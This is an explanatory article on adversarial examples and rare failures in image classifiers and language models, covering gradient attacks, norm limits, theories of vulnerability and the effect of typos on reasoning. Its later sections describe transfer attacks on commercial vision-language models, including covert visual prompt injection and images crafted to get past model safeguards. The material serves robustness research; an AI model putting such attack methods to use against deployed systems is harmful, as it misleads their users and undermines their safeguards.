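# Adversarial examples and rare failures in AI systems deployed at scale

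## What adversarial examples and edge cases are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an AI model gets it wrong, although a person would see no relevant change. An edge case is an unusual input on which a model fails without anyone intending harm, such as a road sign half covered in snow or a question typed in a hurry. Both are instances of a broader problem in machine learning, which is that a model with a very good average score can still fail badly on particular inputs, even ones that don't look difficult to a person.

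The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda to which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Each change was about as large as the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. According to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture, the image-recognition network GoogLeNet classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as "gibbon" with 99.3%.

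Something similar happens with text. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a school arithmetic problem to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. It correctly answered 14. They then simulated hasty typing by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in about one word in ten, the kind of slip that turns "explains" into "expkains". The model now answered 4, a number copied from the problem.

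### What the models take in and put out

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as a function f from m pixel values to one of k labels. Many of the early experiments used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and there are ten possible labels. The network computes a score for every label, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and returns the label with the highest probability. The gibbon's 99.3% is one of these probabilities. It measures how high the network's score for that label was relative to the others, and it can be very high even when the label is wrong, as it was for the panda.

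A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 entries. A common word is often a single token, while a misspelled word tends to break into several, so the keyboard slips lengthened the arithmetic problem from 48 tokens to 63. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

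Randomness can enter when the software picks each token. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same query should give the same answer each time. The usual alternative is to draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up, and at temperature 1.0 the probabilities are unchanged. An early draw can affect everything after it, for example by producing a wrong intermediate sum that later steps build on. Two people who send the same question can therefore get different answers, one right and one wrong. Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding for their open-weight models, so random sampling does not explain the change from 14 to 4.

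A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given failure. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, estimated each question's chance of a correct answer by sampling 20 answers at temperature 1.0. If 18 of the 20 are right, the estimated elicitation probability of a wrong answer is 10%. Twenty samples will often miss much rarer failures. A failure with an elicitation probability of 1% would not appear in about 82% of such tests (0.99^20).

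### Three sources of failure

A model can fail because an adversary chose a perturbation, which is a change to the input such as pixel noise, a typo or a rewording. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the choice matters. They trained a small network on MNIST and searched for the smallest distortion that would make it misread its training images. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel was enough to make it misread all of them, while stronger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors. They describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find.

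Edge cases arise in ordinary use, without a deliberate search. Zhu and colleagues make this distinction for typos. They put typos in randomly chosen words, so the drop in accuracy estimates the average effect of ordinary typing errors, whereas attack programs search for the edit that changes the output most. The typos are simulated and may not closely match what real users type. Edge cases become more common under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

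An ordinary query can also fail by chance, when the model happens to sample a bad answer. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer once in a thousand samples whatever the query, and another always fails on one query in a thousand and never on the rest. A large test would show a 0.1% failure rate for both. After a failure, a user of the first model would nearly always get a correct answer by asking again, while a user of the second never would.

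These sources overlap. An adversary may deliberately make the same typo that a tired user makes by accident, and the model receives the same tokens either way. Bad luck can combine with either kind of input. An awkward wording may raise the elicitation probability from 1% to 40%, and an attacker who can resend the query gets more chances. When Zhang and colleagues put irrelevant text in front of questions, accuracy tended to change somewhat more on questions where a model's answers already varied from sample to sample (a rank correlation of 0.21), though this variation barely predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall. If an image classifier runs the same fixed computation every time, whether it fails depends only on the input.

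### Threat models and the size of a perturbation

Calling a system "robust" means little without saying what it is robust against. A threat model specifies this by stating what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues for using one even when the motive is not security. A claim that a defence works has to be falsifiable, and without a threat model, either no experiment can contradict it or any experiment can. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also organises its official terminology around attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge.

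An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C is the classifier, y the true label and x_adv the altered input. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x_adv) ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds when C(x_adv) = y*, where y* is the label the attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues published a set of targeted examples, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". Untargeted attacks are harder to resist because any wrong label counts as a success.

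Attackers are usually classed by their knowledge as white-box, with full access to the model, or black-box, able only to send queries and see the results. Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. They can train a substitute model on similar pictures, build adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real classifier.

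What the attacker may change is usually an upper bound, written ε (epsilon), on the distance between the original input and the altered one, as in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019). Two ways of measuring that distance dominate. If η is the perturbation, the list of changes η₁, η₂, …, ηₙ to the n pixels, then:

- the largest-change norm is the biggest single change, ‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ|;
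- the Euclidean norm is the ordinary straight-line length, ‖η‖₂ = √(η₁² + η₂² + … + ηₙ²).

The Euclidean norm and the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any pixel, can rank perturbations very differently. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.01 gives a maximum norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives the same Euclidean norm, but the maximum norm is 28 times as large. A limit on one norm can therefore allow changes that the same limit on the other forbids.

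Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of ε = 0.007 for their altered photograph and ε = 0.25 for MNIST digits, where the noise is clearly visible. They argued for the larger limit because each pixel of a digit is effectively either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. Text has no natural counterpart to these norms, so Zhu and colleagues counted the share of words they corrupted, from 5% to 30%.

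### Average-case and worst-case measures

The failure rate is the probability that a model fails, averaged over queries from a stated distribution. For a classifier f, it is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for an input x and its true label y drawn from that distribution. For a language model with random sampling, it is the mean elicitation probability over the queries. When the failure is a wrong answer, accuracy is 1 minus the failure rate.

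Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. An input counts as a success only if f(x + η) = y for every perturbation η within the limit ε. Nobody can try every perturbation on a large model, so researchers run an attack and report the share of inputs that the model still gets right. This figure can be too high, because a better attack may find failures that the first one missed.

A classifier can have high accuracy on random inputs and zero robust accuracy. For example, a classifier might have to decide whether a number between 0 and 1 is above or below one half, and answer correctly except in bands 0.000001 wide, centred on every multiple of 0.001 (with half a band at each end of the range). The bands take up a thousandth of the range, so the classifier is 99.9% accurate on numbers drawn at random. But every number is within 0.0005 of the middle of a band, so an attacker who can shift the input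 by up to 0.0005 can always cause an error without crossing the true boundary at one half. Robust accuracy at that limit is therefore zero.

Real models come close to this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images perturbed within ε = 0.25. Their attack finds the exact worst perturbation for a model this simple, so the model's true robust accuracy is 1%.

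Neither number can stand in for the other. An accuracy of 99.9% gives no assurance against someone who searches for errors, and a robust accuracy of zero does not tell a user with no enemies how often the model will fail. Between them lies the tail, the small share of queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which an average can hide even when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues looked at a closely related group. They put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of benchmark questions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and measured how far accuracy fell on the worst-hit tenth of the questions:

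| Model and benchmark | Change in average accuracy (points) | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | −3.0 | 53.2 |

The averages barely move because gains on other questions offset many of the losses. Picking out the worst tenth after the fact exaggerates the damage, since some questions land there only because of unlucky samples. Zhang and colleagues estimated that effect by resampling the answers given without the extra text, and the table shows the losses after subtracting it. The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a list of questions on which one model got worse is a poor guide to the next model's failures.

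### Early history

Research on deliberate evasion is older than modern neural networks. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These filters were linear classifiers, which in effect added up points for and against each word in a message. A spammer could misspell a few words typical of spam, or add some that usually appear in legitimate mail, and the total would fall below the threshold while the message stayed readable. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images. Filter makers responded with software that extracted the text, and spammers added random noise to the images to defeat it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning was suitable for settings with an adversary, and sorted the possible attacks into types.

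In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues identified the problem in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network and image they studied, they found an imperceptibly different copy of the image that the network misclassified, although researchers had assumed that such small changes would not affect recognition. Some of these copies also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely different images. Across pairs of MNIST models, the second model misread between 2% and 87% of the images built to fool the first.

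Much of the later literature dates the field from this paper. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception, and complain that work on deep networks rediscovered things that spam and malware researchers already knew. The filters that spammers had evaded a decade earlier were linear, yet early explanations of the neural-network results blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

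## How an imperceptible change to an image misleads a classifier

### The gradient methods

The noise that turned the panda into a gibbon looks random, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it from the network's own weights. Their procedure, the fast gradient sign method, has four steps:

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss J(θ, x, y), a measure of error in which θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With "panda" at 57.7% the loss is 0.55, and if that probability fell to 1% the loss would be 4.6.
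2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ. It contains one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Replace each of these numbers with its sign, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image: x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The second step uses backpropagation, as training does. Training computes how the loss depends on the weights and changes them to lower it, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. Because the limit applies to every pixel separately, the attack can ignore the size of each gradient entry, and even a pixel with little influence is worth changing by the full ε.

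A gradient describes the loss accurately only near the original image, so a single step is an approximation, but it can still cause many errors. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one type of neural network misread 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives an error rate of about 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rate stayed in that range as ε, the size of the step, grew by a factor of 16.

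Several short steps work better. Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after each step of size α and then pulls any pixel that has gone too far back to the limit:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and Π pulls pixels back to within ε of their original values. Suppose ε is 0.03, α is 0.01, and three steps have raised a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53. If the fourth step is also upward, Π keeps the pixel at 0.53, but if the gradient has changed sign, the step lowers it to 0.52.

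In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final perturbations were very different, with angles between them close to 90°, but they raised the loss by similar amounts. An image therefore has many adversarial versions that are about equally harmful. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though their runs could not exclude a rare, much worse perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack.

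### How tiny changes add up

A linear model shows why changes too small to see can matter. It multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score. A perturbation η changes the score by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, the attacker gets the largest increase by giving every ηᵢ the size ε and the same sign as its weight. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

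A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values, three for each pixel. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 0.004, roughly the smallest step of an 8-bit image whose values run from 0 to 1. Changing one input by ε in the right direction lowers the score by 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004, and changing all 150,528 this way lowers it by about 6.0. In a logistic regression, that reduces a prediction of 95% to about 4%.

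Random signs barely change the score because about half of the contributions are positive and half negative, so most of them cancel. The variances of independent contributions add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √n times that of a single contribution. With √n equal to 388, the typical change in the score is 0.00004 × 388, or about 0.016. A change of that size in the harmful direction lowers the 95% prediction to 94.9%. The chance that random signs would move the score by 0.1 or more in that direction is less than one in a billion.

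Choosing the signs therefore multiplies the effect by n/√n = √n, which is 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit and 388 for the colour image. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack in training. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples.

The attack works because natural images line up only weakly with the model's weights. Having many inputs isn't enough on its own to make a model fragile, because the ordinary content of the image also adds up over all 150,528 values. If that content lined up with the weights as well as the perturbation does, scores would run into the hundreds and a shift of 6 wouldn't matter.

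### From rare errors to nearby errors

Random noise sometimes causes a classifier to make an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use the rate of these errors to work out how close an adversarial example must be to the original image.

Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise to an image, which means shifting each input value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the classifier is linear, its errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary at some distance d from the original image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. It exceeds d with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is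 the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting this equal to μ and solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The random noise has a typical Euclidean norm of σ√n, or about 388σ for the colour image. Someone who knew the right direction could therefore cause an error with a perturbation about 167 times shorter than the random noise, which causes an error in 1% of cases.

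The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers errors of any shape. Let E be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong, with probability μ under the noise. The theorem states that the chance of a noisy image lying within distance r of E is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

This expression reaches one half when r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). At least half of the noisy images are therefore within that distance of an error. In other words, the median distance to an error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), and a flat boundary is the best case for the defender. The bound grows very slowly as errors become rarer:

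| Share of noisy images misclassified (μ) | Median distance to an error is at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion makes errors ten million times rarer but less than triples the distance from an image to the nearest error. An attacker can therefore still reach errors that are too rare for any ordinary test to find.

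The theorem concerns distances from noisy images, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. For clean images the formula is exact only when the boundary is flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well it fits real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet fell close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one ImageNet photograph, the network labelled 0.1% of copies "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08. The noisy copies were typically about 31 from the original photograph, but the formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

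In many of the two-dimensional slices drawn through image space, errors from noise and errors from the attack also lay in the same connected region. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets.

The link between resistance to small perturbations and accuracy in noise may not hold when a network is far from linear. One MNIST network trained on adversarial examples resisted small perturbations, but its accuracy in noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but helps much less against large ones.

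### Explanation 1: local linearity

The arithmetic explains how small changes can add up, but not why trained networks respond so strongly to patterns that mean nothing to people. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are too linear. Engineers build them largely from linear parts to make them easier to train, so a change that fools a linear model should fool them too.

If this explanation is right, one-step attacks that need little computation should work, and the wrong label should persist as the attacker moves further in the same direction. Both predictions hold. Less linear models should also behave differently, and one did to some extent. A radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs near a stored template, misread 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%.

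Taken literally, the linear account is false. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and compute an exactly linear function inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version were in different regions, and that the networks were less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. A looser version of the account is compatible with this result, because a function made of many short linear pieces can still be nearly linear overall, and the distances that Ford and colleagues measured suggest that it often is. But the approximation gets worse with distance. As Mądry and colleagues allowed larger perturbations, the harmful directions agreed less and less with the gradient at the original image. Linearity also doesn't explain why a network's weights point in those directions.

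### Explanation 2: predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traces the problem to the data. It argues that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that networks learn them because training rewards only accuracy. A network can therefore rely on a pattern that people can't see just as it relies on a tail or a pair of ears.

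"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if changing each image in the worst allowed way can make that average negative.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, the researchers picked a label at random and perturbed the image until an ordinary network gave it that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be classified as "cat", and it went into a new training set with that label. To a person, nearly the whole set looked wrongly labelled. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, a new network trained on this set should have classified about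 10% of ordinary test images correctly, the rate for guessing. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

Some of this could come from visible features, if the perturbations had strengthened them slightly. A second version of the experiment addressed this by giving every image in a class the same wrong label. All dogs might be labelled "cat", for example, so visible features pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly. This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, because it shows that at least some adversarial perturbations contain information about real classes.

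Ilyas and colleagues did not show that all adversarial examples exploit learned features. They themselves point to work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns untrained networks, which have learned nothing from data, so learned features cannot be the cause of their adversarial examples.

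Researchers also disagree about what the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are less useful than natural image features, because a model can't learn good general representations from them alone.

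### Explanation 3: high-dimensional geometry

In another group of explanations, adversarial examples result from the high number of dimensions alone, whatever the network has learned. In many high-dimensional distributions, a set with a small probability can still lie close to almost every point, as the isoperimetric inequality shows for Gaussian noise. If natural images had this property, any classifier that made occasional mistakes would have an adversarial example close to almost every image.

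*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs of such results for several idealised kinds of data. Gilmer and colleagues began with points on concentric spheres. Later proofs showed that for points spread through a high-dimensional cube, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if no class is too densely concentrated. Other work found that a classifier can avoid them when each class occupies a sufficiently small part of the space.

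Natural images may well be of the second kind, since most arrangements of pixels look like static. Human vision already resists these perturbations, which is another reason to doubt that robustness is impossible for natural images. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. It notes that a robust classifier may exist but be very hard to find with available algorithms.

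*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a newer version of the argument. It estimates the number of dimensions in the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For the networks tested, this number was orders of magnitude higher than for the natural images that people assign to that class. A set that extends in so many more directions is more likely to pass close to any given photograph, including photographs of other things. This account describes the fragility precisely but doesn't explain why training produces such high-dimensional sets.

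### Explanation 4: features in overlapping directions

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store information. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature such as "has wheels" corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes in a space of that size. Networks store more features than there are dimensions by using directions that partly overlap, which is called superposition.

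Overlap causes interference. If vⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength, the network's reading of the feature is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features i. Natural images activate few features at once, so the second term usually stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, each chosen so that its interference pushes the same way. This is the linear arithmetic again, with features in place of pixels.

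Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks where they could control the overlap. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, projected gradient descent found perturbations close to those their theory predicted (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image model, on CIFAR-10. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", following the overlaps between those classes.

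The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions in the vision transformers, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89, but ordinary accuracy dropped to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded, so something else must account for much of the vulnerability there. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

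In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, increasing superposition made the networks more fragile, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they estimated that a clean image activates about 126 features in the last layer they studied, while an image altered by projected gradient descent activates about 351. This fits the idea that an attack combines many small pushes. But nobody can yet change superposition directly in a realistic network and measure the effect on robustness, so Gorton and Lewis can't say how much of the problem it causes.

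The explanations conflict less than some of the papers' titles suggest. Features that people don't use can be real patterns in the data, and a network can store them in overlapping directions and combine them nearly linearly. The relabelling experiment makes it hard to dismiss adversarial examples as pure noise, but useful features probably don't account for all of them, given the results from untrained networks and "adversarial bugs".

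### Why a perturbation transfers to other models

The gradient methods require the model's weights, which companies often keep secret. Secrecy gives limited protection because perturbations often transfer, meaning that one computed on a substitute model also misleads the target.

Transfer would be very surprising if each network's errors were random. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks with similar training data all resemble the same linear classifier. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then showed those images to a simple linear classifier. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging networks doesn't remove the shared errors. When the researchers combined twelve networks with different random starting points, examples aimed at just one of them still fooled the combination 87.9% of the time.

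Shared features would also make adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on data relabelled with the help of one network. The designs that learned more from this data were fooled more often by that network's adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues tested transfer using artificial data. When the features in the data varied independently, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Real image collections contain many such correlations, for example between wheels and roads.

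### Transfer to current vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model uses to write its answer. Attacks also transfer to these systems, including commercial ones with secret weights.

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests an attack meant to make these models describe an image in words the attacker chooses. Under two scoring criteria, it reports success rates of 81% and 74% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 79% and 81% on Google's Gemini-2.5. Older transfer attacks mostly failed in the same test, so a low success rate with an old method is weak evidence that a model is robust. Anthropic's Claude-4.5 was the most resistant of the models tested.

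*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from newer models, obtained through their ordinary web interfaces. Gemini-3.5-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. These examples show that the same image can mislead systems from three companies, but because they were selected, they don't show how often this happens.

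Attacks transfer more easily between models that share parts. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) lists several open models, among them LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, that use the same image encoder, OpenAI's CLIP. The paper tested captioning models on images built to fool a classifier, without further changes. On average, the captions mentioned the attacker's chosen object as part of the scene for about 30% of ordinary images and 41% of infrared ones. The threat model is different because the attack used a visible logo rather than imperceptible noise, but the result illustrates a common-mode failure, in which one flaw makes many systems fail on the same input.

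Some attacks don't transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, images designed to get one vision-language model past its safeguards failed on others. In the paper's own experiments on 16 open models, text designed for the same purpose could transfer. The paper suggests that the images fail because an image acts on the language model like a direct disturbance of its internal activations, and a disturbance that works on one model may not work on another. Attacks that cause false captions probably transfer better because they depend on what the picture appears to show, which different encoders have learned to represent in similar ways.

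## How typos and rewording change a language model's answer

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to a sentence is one character. Even that can alter the tokens a language model receives.

### From a misspelt word to a wrong answer

Most tokenizers start with individual characters and repeatedly join neighbouring pieces, following a list of merges learned from a large collection of text. For a common word such as "explains", the merges continue until the whole word is one token. In "expkains", the "k" blocks most of those merges, and the tokenizer leaves fragments, perhaps "exp", "k" and "ains". A typo that a reader might not notice has then replaced the token for "explains" with three different tokens.

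Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns in training and uses to represent the token. The embedding of "ains" reflects the contexts in which that fragment normally occurs. The model has to infer from the combination of fragments that the writer meant "explains".

A language model learns almost nothing about a token that hardly ever appears in its training data. Such tokens can arise because developers usually fix the vocabulary before training starts, sometimes using a different collection of text. A string that was common in that collection can get its own token but be nearly absent from the training data, so its embedding stays close to its random starting values. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary. When users asked GPT-3 models to repeat it, the token often caused the models to produce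 an unrelated word, even though the text contained no error.

The embeddings then pass through the model's layers. In each layer, attention lets a token draw information from earlier ones. For token i, the model computes a positive weight Aᵢⱼ for each token j up to and including i, then forms the weighted average Σ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token j. The weights sum to 1, so giving more weight to fragments leaves less for other tokens.

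Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to damaged tokens, and they call the growth of this share when typos are added "attention diversion". The share was 67% in their arithmetic problem where typos changed the answer from 14 to 4. That example is extreme, since Llama-3.1-8B gave damaged tokens 7.7% of its attention on average at the same rate of keyboard slips.

If the model misreads a quantity in the first line of its working, later lines will use the wrong value, and the answer can be wrong even if the rest of the reasoning is sound.

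Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, measured how often an early error carries through to the final answer. They gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a school arithmetic problem, either unaltered or with a flaw added, and asked them to finish it. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and receives 42 more, but the altered working gave the total as 54 instead of 56. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the altered working gave 40 − 7 as 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, recalculated and got the right answer.

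| Change to the partial solution | Average loss, 13 models (points) | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| Switched units, such as minutes to seconds | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

Wrong arithmetic hurt the small models most and did not hurt Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each result is based on 100 problems, and the unit results are hard to interpret because many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer. The test may also make large models look better than they are. Some of the planted errors were obvious, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and a model can find them by redoing the calculation. Redoing the calculations doesn't help when a model has misread a quantity in the question, because the calculations that follow are correct.

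### What a typo damages

Zhu and colleagues compared typos with filler such as "um" and "you know" to test whether typos do damage only by lengthening the prompt, since a misspelt prompt usually contains more tokens than a clean one. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean prompts and 84.0% with filler. It scored 70.6% when one word in ten contained a letter from a neighbouring key, and 56.9% when one word in ten had two adjacent letters swapped. With typos in three words out of ten, average accuracy across all models and benchmarks fell from 74% to below 40%.

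Filler that lengthens the prompt is nearly harmless. It is harder to show that typos lower accuracy by breaking up tokens. In a control with 500 GSM8K problems, Zhu and colleagues padded clean prompts with neutral words until they were as long as the misspelt ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% on the padded prompts, 64.2% with keyboard slips and 68.2% with swapped letters. Compared with padding, the model got ten fewer answers right with keyboard slips and ten more with swapped letters. Typos also did much less damage here than in the main test, where keyboard slips lowered the same model's score from 69.8% to 51.8%.

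Stronger support comes from a regression on 4,160 questions that the models had answered correctly without typos. The odds of a wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.93 for each standard deviation increase in fragmentation, and by a factor of 2.84 after controlling for length. But the analysis pooled light and heavy typing errors, and the most fragmented prompts tended to have the most wrong letters. The regression therefore can't fully separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of the number of wrong letters.

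Errors that break up tokens more do not always do more harm. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, solved 95 of 100 clean GSM8K problems and 79 when letters were swapped. It solved 93 with character confusions typical of scanned documents, although these broke up the tokens about three times as much as the swaps did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors leave fragments that are familiar to the model.

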